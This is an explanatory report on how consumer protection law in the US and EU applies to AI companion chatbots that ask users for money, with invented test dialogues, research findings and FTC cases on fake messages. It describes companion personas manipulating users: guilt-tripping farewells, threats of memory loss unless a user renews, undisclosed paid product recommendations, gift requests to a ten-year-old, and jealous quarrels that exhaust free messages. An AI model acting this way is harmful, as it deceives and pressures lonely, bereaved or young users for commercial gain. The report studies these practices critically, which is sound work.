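# Consumer protection law and AI companions that ask their users for money

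## Companion products, how they earn money, and the laws that might apply

A companion product is a chatbot built or marketed to keep up a personal relationship with its user over many conversations. The user talks with a persona, an invented character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. The persona has a name, a manner, stated feelings and some memory of what the user has told it. The operator is the company that offers the product and receives the money. Most operators offer some conversation for free and charge for the rest, and in some products the persona takes part in the selling. Consumer protection law, which governs how businesses may treat their customers, is the obvious place to look for limits on these practices, although legislators wrote most of it before such products existed.

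### The products and their users

A companion remembers the user and the relationship continues after it answers, whereas with a general assistant the session closes, as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining companion chatbot*. The distinction is not sharp, because many people confide in general assistants, which fall outside the definition unless the operator builds or markets them for the relationship. Enjoy-AI Town, a life simulation whose users create a character and live among AI neighbours, is a borderline case of a different kind.

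Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai are the companion apps mentioned most often. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), reporting data from the analytics firm Appfigures, lists all four and puts total downloads of companion apps at 220 million by July 2025. PolyBuzz and Chai earn the most revenue, followed by the Korean app Zeta, according to DigitalToday (2026), which draws on data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

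The market is small compared with that for general assistants, but it is growing fast. Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026) gives revenue of $150 million for the first quarter of 2026, and DigitalToday reports that this was about 30 percent more than in the previous quarter. Appfigures had counted $82 million for the first half of 2025. The two firms may define the category differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Figures for in-app purchases also exclude advertising and web payments. Data on single companies is less complete. Chai AI (2026) announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July, but this is the company's own claim in a press release, and such figures normally project current subscriptions over a year instead of adding up money already received.

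The best figures come from Character Technologies, the operator of Character.AI, which petitioned for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive signed a sworn declaration the next day. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports from that declaration that the product has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. It is unclear from the filing whether that average dates from before or after the company closed open-ended chat to users under 18, a change it began in October 2025. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. That is about 44 cents of monthly revenue per user, against costs of a little over a dollar. Few users pay. Rijo gives about 139,000 subscribers for December 2024, which is roughly 1% of the current user count. An operator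 in that position has to find more paying users, get more money from each one, or earn more from advertising to the rest.

Many users of AI companions are young. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to US state attorneys general, Character.AI holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Many of these accounts may be dormant, so the figures don't measure active users.

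Character.AI has stayed open through the bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the platform's buyer, with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users keep their characters and chat histories, which transfer to the buyer, but the accounts of users under 18 do not transfer. The bankruptcy court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale around the end of the month. An adult user can therefore keep the same persona, with the same memories, under a new operator.

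### How operators charge, and when

The simplest way to charge users is a subscription, a monthly or yearly fee that buys more messages, a better model or extra features and renews until the user cancels. The app usually shows the offer on a full screen when the user first opens it, and again when the user taps something reserved for subscribers. Renewals happen outside the conversation, as automatic charges to a card or an app-store account. The chat matters again when a user is thinking of cancelling but still talks to the persona every evening. Character.AI's subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026.

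Virtual coins split a payment into two steps. The user first buys a pack of coins with real money, then spends them inside the chat on gifts for the persona or new scenes. In Enjoy-AI Town, users spend a currency called Coins on food, gifts and items made by other users, and this spending counts toward a score for intimacy with the character. A second currency, Hearts, opens story chapters and core interactions, and a subscription makes the relationship advance faster. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, describes this system in *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) and puts the app's revenue at $3.0 million for the 30 days to 28 November 2026, with about 86 percent of it from the United States. A year earlier the app took in about $91,000 a month. Monthly revenue kept rising after free Coins became harder to earn in August 2026, though Huxiu has no evidence that the change caused the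 increase.

In a design like this, the user pays to advance the relationship, or at least the score that represents it. The app can offer gifts for sale whenever one would fit, such as after a quarrel, on a birthday, or just before the next level. Because the user bought the coins earlier, perhaps days before, the screen may show no price in dollars when the user gives the gift.

Some operators allow a certain number of free messages per day or hour and ask for payment when the user tries to send one more. A user may never reach this limit in a five-minute chat, but will reach it in the middle of a long and difficult conversation, before they can answer the persona's last message. The limit also has a legitimate purpose, since every reply uses the operator's computing power.

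Locked images and locked modes bring the charge closest to the dialogue. The chat shows a blurred picture, or an option such as a voice call or romantic role-play, that the user must pay to open. A locked image typically appears directly after a message from the persona, so the user sees the message and the price together. A locked mode is often a menu item, but it can also come up when the user's messages lead towards it.

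Operators can also earn money from advertising, without asking users to pay. Advertisers pay the operator to show ads to users, who may then buy from the advertisers. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 through several advertising networks. Its monthly advertising income grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of the company's revenue. Ordinary ads usually appear before a chat opens or between messages, and users can recognise them as ads. An operator could also sell product recommendations that the persona makes in conversation, with no break to mark them as ads. Income from both kinds tends to grow with the time people spend in the app, so an operator that relies on advertising gains from long conversations even if the user never pays.

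### What a dark pattern is

A dark pattern is a design that benefits a business by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. The term dates from 2010. In *The Rebound Effect*, a speech giving personal views, the chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines dark patterns more briefly as design tricks that manipulate consumers into taking unwanted actions (Nguyen, 2024).

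*Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) gives two examples of ordinary dark patterns in web shops. In the first, a shop advertises one price, then adds delivery charges and service fees just before the final payment. By then the buyer has created an account and filled in forms, and starting again with another seller would take longer than completing the purchase. In the second, a page displays a ten-minute countdown for an offer that is still available after the time runs out. Dickinson cites a study by Mathur and colleagues that found such false timers on 140 shopping websites.

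Neither example is unlawful merely because it fits the term "dark pattern." Most statutes do not contain the term, and a court decides whether the conduct meets the elements the statute lists, such as whether it was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Designers and researchers use the term far more broadly. One study that Dickinson discusses found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of 240 popular mobile apps, because the researchers counted any interface that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. That would include a pop-up that keeps asking for a rating, which may deceive nobody. Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns in a crawl of 11,000 shopping websites, but only 183 of the sites engaged in practices the researchers called deceptive.

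In another respect, the term "dark pattern" is narrower than the law. Many definitions require that somebody designed the pattern to work against the user. Dickinson stresses that US deception law does not require this, so a confusing screen that a company adopted only because it sold well in tests can be unlawful even if nobody meant to confuse. Some privacy statutes, including California's, do define the term, mainly to establish that agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. For purchases, the label helps an investigator decide where to look, but the investigator must still show that the design broke the law.

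### The laws

Seven legal instruments matter most: four European ones (one of them still a proposal), two US federal statutes, and a family of US state acts.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | Whom it binds | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US), which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices | The FTC; consumers cannot sue under it | Most businesses; some sectors, such as banks, answer to other agencies | Yes |
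| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, ROSCA (US, 2010) | The FTC and state attorneys general | Chiefly online sellers that treat a customer's silence as agreement to further charges, as in automatic renewal | Yes |
| State consumer acts (US) | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers who sue | Businesses that deal with consumers in the state | Yes; wording and remedies differ by state |
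| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, UCPD (EU, 2005) | National consumer authorities and courts | Businesses in almost any trade that deal with consumers | Yes, through each member state's own law |
| Digital Services Act, DSA (EU, 2022), Article 25 on manipulative interfaces | National regulators; the European Commission for the largest platforms | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | Yes |
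| AI Act (EU, 2024) | Mainly national authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | In part; the ban on certain manipulative systems has applied since February 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act, DFA proposal (EU, 2026) | Nobody yet | If adopted, businesses that sell to consumers online | No |

The last row covers a proposal that the European Commission put forward on 11 November 2026 to tackle unfair online commercial practices (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each change the proposal, and it does not bind operators until they agree on a text.

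Section 5, the state acts and the UCPD are general laws, so they apply to a companion product just as they apply to a furniture shop. The other laws have narrower conditions. ROSCA mostly covers charges that recur unless the customer objects, so it fits a subscription much better than a single gift. Article 25 of the DSA applies only to an "online platform", which is roughly a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. A product where users publish characters for one another is more likely to qualify than a private chat with a single persona. The Commission's direct supervision under the DSA begins at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Character.AI reports 12 million worldwide.

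Enforcers have used these rules mostly against buttons, screens and checkout flows. The FTC sued Amazon over how customers joined and tried to leave its Prime subscription, and it settled with Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, over an interface in which a single button press could trigger a purchase. The closest older equivalent to a persona's appeal is what designers call confirmshaming, where the button for refusing an offer carries a label such as "No thanks, I don't want to save money". A shop shows every visitor the same label, whereas companion software may write a message for one person, using what that person has confided over months, in the voice of a character the person cares about. The payment screen that follows may have no faults, with a clear price and a cancel button that is easy to find. It is an open question whether laws that enforcers have tested on screens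 also cover such messages.

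## What it means for a persona to ask for money, and what has been observed

Persona-driven solicitation is a request or inducement to spend money that meets three conditions: it is made in the persona's voice, the persona's relationship with the user supplies the reason to pay, and the operator gains. This fairly narrow definition excludes much of what people object to in companion products, including most of what researchers have studied so far.

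### The three conditions

A message counts as the persona speaking when it reaches the user as the character's own words. A plain paywall doesn't count. ChatGPT, for example, shows users how many messages they have left with its better model and suggests an upgrade "to keep the conversation going", according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a taxonomy from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit. Someone in the middle of a difficult conversation may well feel pressed by that notice, but it visibly comes from the company. A banner advert doesn't count either, because it visibly comes from the advertiser.

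Pictures are harder to classify. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that Replika puts the persona's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and that the avatar expresses positive sentiments when the user buys something for it. The silent avatar on the subscription screens probably doesn't meet the definition, but the positive sentiments do if they encourage another purchase. The researchers could not agree on whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern.

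The easiest way to apply the condition about the relationship is to ask whether a shop assistant could have said the same thing with the same effect. A shop assistant could say "Premium includes voice calls", but "I've been wanting to hear your voice" only works from someone the user cares about. A persona that accurately answers a question about prices is therefore not soliciting in this sense, even though it is the one speaking and the operator may make a sale. Flattery alone is not soliciting either, because it draws on the relationship but doesn't ask for money. If the persona flatters the user on Monday and asks for a gift on Thursday, the definition covers the request, and the earlier flattery helps explain why it worked.

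The operator gains if it receives the subscription fee or the price of the coins, or if a third party pays it a commission. A persona that urges a user to donate to a flood appeal is not soliciting for the operator unless the operator keeps a share. Trying to prolong a chat also does not count as asking for money, because the user spends only time, even if the operator profits from that time by selling advertising. The distinction is less clear where each message costs coins or uses up a free allowance, because keeping the user talking then leads to a charge.

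The definition does not require that the persona lie, that anyone at the company plan the message, or that the user regret paying. Joshi and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a manipulative line that no designer wrote, but they add that the differences between platforms suggest design choices are usually the underlying cause. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed a 20-year-old whose companion claimed to share his experience of being autistic in a family that did not understand. He found that this helped his mental health and thought it was worth the $40 he paid.

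Chen and Hiniker have a related concept, relationship-based deceptive patterns, which Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had also set out in a workshop paper that June. These interface patterns exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The concept is wider than persona-driven solicitation in that it covers time and attention as well as money, so it includes a persona that begs a user not to log off. It is narrower in that the user must be acting against their own interest, which excludes a persona's honest appeal to buy something the user is glad to have. The concept also covers some older designs, including confirmshaming and on-screen characters that pressure the viewer to do something.

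### Five test dialogues

The following five dialogues are invented. They include facts about the software and the money that a user would not see but a court would want to know.

In the locked photo example, a man on a free plan has talked with Mia most evenings for three weeks, and the conversations have become romantic. One night Mia writes, "I took a picture for you. I was a bit nervous about sending it," and sends a blurred image. When he taps it, a screen offers a subscription at $19.99 a month, with the price and cancellation terms in plain view. He closes the screen, and Mia writes, "That's okay. Maybe one day you'll want to see me." The picture does not exist yet, and the software will generate it if he subscribes.

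In the plea to renew, a widow pays for Premium by the year. Her persona, Theo, has learned her children's names and much about her marriage. The morning after she turns off automatic renewal, Theo writes, "Without Premium I will forget you. Please don't let that happen to us." In the true version of this dialogue, the operator deletes a user's stored memories when Premium ends. In the false version, it keeps them, and Theo would remember her equally well on the free plan.

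A woman tells Ada, her AI companion, that she has barely slept since her partner moved out. Ada asks about her nights and reassures her over several messages. Then Ada writes, "I hate thinking of you lying awake. There are some herbal drops I really believe would help you," and gives the brand and a link. The maker of the drops pays the operator a commission on each sale, but this is not disclosed anywhere in the chat.

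In the child's gift case, the user is a ten-year-old girl who has told the persona, a cartoon fox named Pip, her age. Pip writes, "It's my birthday and nobody brought me anything. Could you get me the red scarf? It's only 200 coins!" The girl has coins left from a pack her father bought. When they run out, the app offers another pack and charges his stored card. The gift screen shows the price only in coins.

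A companion app allows 50 free messages a day. A student has about 30 left when her persona, Leo, accuses her of caring more about a classmate than about him. She denies it, but he doesn't believe her. She apologises, and he tells her to prove that she means it. Half an hour later, she has used up her free messages and the quarrel is unresolved. The app then offers her 100 more messages for $2.99, though Leo has never mentioned money.

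Four of these fairly clearly meet the definition. The paid recommendation counts because the operator gains a commission, even though the user never pays the operator. The quarrel is doubtful because Leo makes no request, so it counts only if picking a fight can be an inducement to spend. It seems to be one if Leo quarrels more as the free allowance runs down. If he quarrels equally often with subscribers who have unlimited messages, his jealousy looks more like part of the character, perhaps one the user chose. We can't tell which from a single transcript.

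### Appeals to pay in existing apps

The locked photo has the closest real precedent, which Joshi and colleagues take from a 2024 complaint seeking an investigation of Replika. The app sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not open, and the chatbot wrote, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". That sentence meets all three conditions, and the word "together" ties the purchase to the relationship. But this is only one exchange in an adversarial document, so it doesn't establish how often Replika sent such messages or whether it still does.

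The timing of such an offer may matter as much as its wording, because a user who starts for free may already be attached to the persona by the first request for money. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)*, Boine, who works on technology law at the European University Institute, discusses how free-to-start business models can foster dependency.

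For a more systematic look there is the evaluation by Rauh and colleagues, who went through five apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started from a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let users customise the character. One researcher followed a script in each app. The script covered sign-up, free use, a small purchase of in-app currency, a subscription and its cancellation. Two researchers then annotated the later recordings independently, with this result:

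| Kind of dark pattern | Cases recorded | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The app hid, delayed or misstated information | 87 | 4 |
| The app skewed or restricted the user's choices | 100 | 8 |
| Anything else that seemed to be a dark pattern | 89 | 11 |

The disputes are few partly because the two annotators of each app met afterwards to match and discuss what they had recorded. They aimed to catch as much as possible rather than to agree fully, so the figures do not measure how reliably two people would spot the same pattern on their own. Many disputes were about when ordinary selling becomes manipulation. Courts also find that line hard to draw, and a count of 276 cases does not settle where it falls.

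Selling was the dominant theme in these cases. Fifteen of the annotations about choices concerned subscription pages, and another 20 concerned in-app adverts for subscriptions. Most of the examples are familiar from other software, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. Some use the user's relationship with the persona to sell. Paradot showed the user a message saying that it was creating memories, and when the user clicked to see them, it showed a pitch to upgrade. That pitch came from the operator rather than the persona. Three of the apps also give the relationship a level, which users can raise by certain actions.

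Rauh and colleagues also ran a test relevant to the plea to renew, in which they told the character in each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats, and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character walked away after a slightly guilt-inducing reply, and Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies to one new user, so they are weak evidence of how the apps usually behave. But Nomi's character was responding to a customer who proposed to stop paying, and it gave the friendship as the reason to stay.

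It does not threaten any loss beyond the departure. Theo's message does threaten a further loss, a pattern that Joshi and colleagues say nobody has yet observed in an AI chatbot. They call it "payment to avoid negative consequences". It is familiar from games, where players pay to keep progress or rewards they already have, and they describe how it could spread to chatbots, for example through a threat to erase stored memories unless the user upgrades. They built their taxonomy by collecting dark patterns from research on other technologies, keeping the 37 that could apply to chatbots, and looking for examples, which they found for only some of the patterns. They also had no evidence of companies exploiting users at moments of emotional vulnerability, for instance by showing them adverts then. As of May 2026, both the plea to renew and the paid recommendation went beyond the practices they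 could document.

The evidence that arguments with an AI companion can cost users money comes from one woman's account. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chat histories. A 23-year-old who used an app called BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and that she then had to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages each day. In an argument, she said, "you'll use up your limits really fast, and then you have to pay". Another participant, on a different app, said her companion accused her of being unfaithful and made her explain herself over and over, but she did not connect this with money.

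Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, so their participants may be unusually involved users. The participants also chose which excerpts to share. The interviews are good evidence that a quarrel can lead to a paywall and a user can notice the connection. They can't show how often this happens, or whether the operator tuned the character to do it. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce jealous scenes without that tuning.

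None of these studies includes a child who was asked for coins. The nearest evidence is older than language models. Chen and Hiniker describe pressure from on-screen characters as an early relationship-based pattern, citing 2022 research by Radesky and colleagues on manipulative design in mobile apps that children use. Those characters spoke fixed lines, whereas Pip could mention the girl's birthday or what she said about her father.

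### Appeals to stay

The largest body of evidence concerns what companions say when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. An operator can therefore often tell from a user's words that they are about to leave.

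They then audited six apps by sending 200 farewells to each. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the character before saying goodbye. Two authors classified each reply. Across PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by their criteria. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and the next implied that leaving would hurt the character. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies.

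Flourish, the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, had a rate of zero. Rates for the other five ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The business model can't fully explain these differences, because Chai sold extras and carried adverts too, yet its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but only the apps' side of the conversations was real. Every goodbye came after four exchanges, so the audit measured only how the apps respond to new users and has no data on people who have used them for years.

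To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, called Jessie. The software then told participants to send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in a short scripted exchange and rated, among other things, whether they would stop using such an app. The averages were:

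| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

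All five lines kept people longer than the neutral reply. Press accounts, including the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), often lead with the result that engagement rose as much as 14-fold. The figure is correct, but the baseline was very low because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing more. The most effective tactic produced between three and four additional messages and kept people about 80 seconds longer.

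The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant said again that they intended to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too." In the statistical analysis, curiosity explained the effect of the hint about one more thing, and anger explained part of the extra messages for all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. These findings make it hard for an operator to defend the tactics by saying that users like them.

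The plea to renew relies on guilt, so the finding that guilt had no effect should be treated with some caution. Participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, on the instructions of a study that was paying them. A further experiment with 1,160 people found no difference between five and fifteen minutes of prior conversation, but it tested only the curiosity tactic, and fifteen minutes is too short to form a relationship. In an earlier study mentioned by the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete her companion after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Guilt may well work on such users even if it had no effect in the laboratory.

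The ratings in the last column of the table suggest that anyone who relies on complaints to find misconduct could miss the most effective tactic. Needy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app and warn others. They also raised the average score for whether the company deserved to be sued, from 17 out of 100 for the neutral reply to 31 for the needy reply and 37 for the coercive, arm-grabbing reply. The curiosity tactic, which held people longest, did no better or worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures. An operator that dropped only the tactics users complain about would therefore keep the curiosity tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a webinar summary by De Freitas (2026), adds that this tactic has less effect on people who perceive an intent to manipulate them.

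All of these results concern time, messages, words or stated intentions. Nobody in the experiments paid for anything, and the audit recorded no purchases. The nearest link to spending is the researchers' example of a curiosity hook, in which the companion mentions having taken a selfie and asks whether the user wants to see it. This resembles the locked photo, but without a charge to view it. Curiosity kept people in the chat for another minute or so when satisfying it was free. It might also lead some of them to pay $19.99, but the experiments didn't test this.

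### Whether a chatbot can change what people buy

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did study purchases, but with a shopping assistant instead of a companion. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a Kindle title, which they would receive afterwards. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, with zero for anyone who had noticed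 nothing.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

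The chatbot's persuasion significantly affected which books people chose, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Moving from a search page to a chatbot without persuasion made no significant difference. Labels lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant, so most people chose a promoted book even when they knew that the chatbot would promote certain books. Instructing the chatbot to be subtle made its persuasion weaker and harder to notice.

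This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change which product people choose. It is much weaker evidence about how much they spend, because the books were free to the participants. To measure how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered each person $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions, so there was no sign that persuasion made people value their choice more or less. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2, and decisions about such small sums are a poor guide to whether people would pay for a subscription of $20 a month.

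The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after persuasion, compared with an insignificant 1 point on the search page. Salvi and colleagues call the effect modest, and most people stood by their choice. But only about a third had kept the book in the first place, so a 5-point drop means that learning about the sponsorship changed the decision of roughly one in seven of them.

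The paid recommendation differs from this experiment in ways that could change the result in either direction. Ada's user did not come to shop, and may resent a friend who starts selling to her, much as Jessie's partners resented being held back. But she has also given Ada personal information that no bookshop has, and she does not see competing products alongside the recommendation. Salvi and colleagues cite other recent work on how conversational recommendation systems affect spending, but those systems are not characters to whom the buyer is attached.

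## Deception: when a persona's words mislead a buyer

A seller may lawfully influence what people buy, even by charming them. Deception law applies only when the influence works through a false belief, such as one about what the product does or who is speaking. Some of what personas tell users easily meets that test, but it is harder to apply when a persona talks about its own feelings to a user who knows it is software.

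### The test in the United States and the European Union

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices but does not define them. The FTC (1983) defined them in the *FTC Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress from which two commissioners dissented. Under the statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

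The FTC can establish deception without showing that anyone was misled. Implied claims can be deceptive, and so can omissions, if the seller's other words create a false impression that the missing fact would have corrected. The agency looks at the whole course of dealing, which suits companion products because what a persona said in the first week can change how a user understands an offer in the third. A factual claim is also deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, since consumers assume that sellers have some grounds for the facts they state.

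Sellers aren't liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's policy statement quotes a 1963 decision that gives the example of people who believe all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. A baker isn't liable for their mistake. But a claim doesn't have to mislead most consumers, because misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it.

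When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It would therefore judge Pip's request for a birthday scarf by how an ordinary ten-year-old would understand it. The statement gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples and leaves other groups to the facts of each case, so lonely or bereaved adults could qualify if an operator aims its selling at them. It is less clear how this group test applies when software writes a message for one person, because that person, like Theo's widow, may not belong to any group the operator had in mind.

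The FTC presumes that a claim is material, meaning that it matters to buyers, if it is express or concerns a product's cost, safety or central characteristics. The seller may offer evidence to the contrary. The FTC does not ask whether a buyer's preference is sensible. In a footnote, it cites the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, under which a fact can be material because of "more-or-less sentimental considerations". The same passage covers facts that the speaker knows will matter to the particular listener. An operator whose software has stored a widow's memories of her marriage has a lot of this knowledge about her.

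The closest European rule is Article 6 of the UCPD, on misleading actions. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each fact is correct. In both cases, it must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Transactional decisions include keeping or cancelling a subscription, so Article 6 can apply to Theo's plea even though the widow bought Premium long ago.

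Unlike the American test, Article 6 lists the matters that the falsehood must concern. These include the existence and nature of the product, its main characteristics, its price and the motives for the commercial practice. A persona's feelings are not on the list, so a claimant would have to present them as a characteristic of the product, which isn't absurd if the operator advertises affection. European law also assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a minority's misreading counts for less than in the United States, leaving aside the special rules for vulnerable consumers. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015, in a case about the cable company UPC, that wrong information given to a single customer can be a misleading practice, so an operator can't escape Article 6 by pointing out that nobody else received the same message.

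### Invented admirers and invented messages

The FTC has taken action against several businesses that used fake admirers or fake messages to get people to pay. These cases are the closest precedents for a persona that asks users for money, but they are precedents only in a loose sense. Most ended in settlements, one is unresolved, and no court has decided after a trial that the fake messages were deceptive.

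| Service | What users received | What they had to buy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating's 18 websites (2014) | Romantic messages from made-up profiles | Membership at $10 to $30 a month, to reply | Settlement, $616,165 |
| Ashley Madison (2016) | Messages from fake profiles of women | Paid access, to send messages and chat | Settlement, $828,500 to the FTC and as much again to states |
| Match.com (2019) | Notices of interest from accounts already flagged as likely frauds | A subscription, to see who had written | Settlement in 2025, $14 million, for other conduct |
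| NGL (2024) | Fake anonymous messages | NGL Pro at up to $9.99 a week, to learn the sender | Settlement, $5 million |
| Sendit (2025) | Fake anonymous messages, often sexual | Diamond Membership at up to $9.99 a week, to learn the sender | Suit filed, no reported outcome |

JDI Dating comes closest to a companion product, because software wrote the flirtatious messages. According to the FTC (2014), new users who set up a free profile soon heard from people who seemed to live nearby and want to meet. Nearly all of them were "Virtual Cupids", profiles that the company had created with photos and personal details. The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which users were unlikely to notice and less likely to understand. The FTC charged the company with misrepresenting the source of the messages, and separately with hiding automatic renewals. JDI settled without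 admitting wrongdoing, according to the ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*. The order requires the company to tell potential members clearly that they will hear from profiles that are not real people, but it does not ban such profiles altogether.

The dating site Ashley Madison used what it called "engager profiles" to turn free users into paying ones. It had more than 28,400 of them in 2014, according to MediaPost's *Ashley Madison Settles With FTC Over Hack*. The legal theory was again that the company had misrepresented who was writing. The settlement is a poor guide to the financial penalty for such conduct, because the FTC's case (FTC, 2016) was mainly about the security of 36 million users' data, and the court order suspended most of an $8.75 million judgment.

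NGL drew users in with worry instead of romance. Its app let teenagers collect anonymous messages from friends, and in 2022, when few people were using it, the company began sending its own messages, such as "I know what you did". The FTC alleged that NGL falsely presented these messages as coming from friends, and that it falsely promised to reveal the sender's name to users who paid, but gave them only "hints", such as the time of sending and the type of phone. NGL's executives dismissed users who complained as "suckers". Of the $5 million, $4.5 million is for refunds. The FTC closed the claims process on 6 April 2026 and expected to send payments this year. The order also forbids the company to misrepresent who sent a message on any app.

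The theory has support across party lines. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, disagreed that offering anonymous messaging to teenagers is unlawful in itself, but he backed the fake-message charge "without reservation" and wrote that the Constitution does not protect fraud. He became the FTC's chairman in 2025, and that September the agency took up a case with nearly the same facts. The FTC alleges that Sendit's operator, Iconic Hearts, sent users messages such as "would you ever get with me?" and then sold them a membership to find out who had asked. If the message was fake, the buyer got false information about a sender who did not exist. The complaint also calls the use of these messages on minors unfair. In January 2026 the FTC's case page, *United States of America, Plaintiff v. Iconic Hearts Holdings, Inc*, listed the suit as pending. By May,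 Law360's *United States of America v. Iconic Hearts Holdings Inc. et al* (2025) listed no news coverage after the filing.

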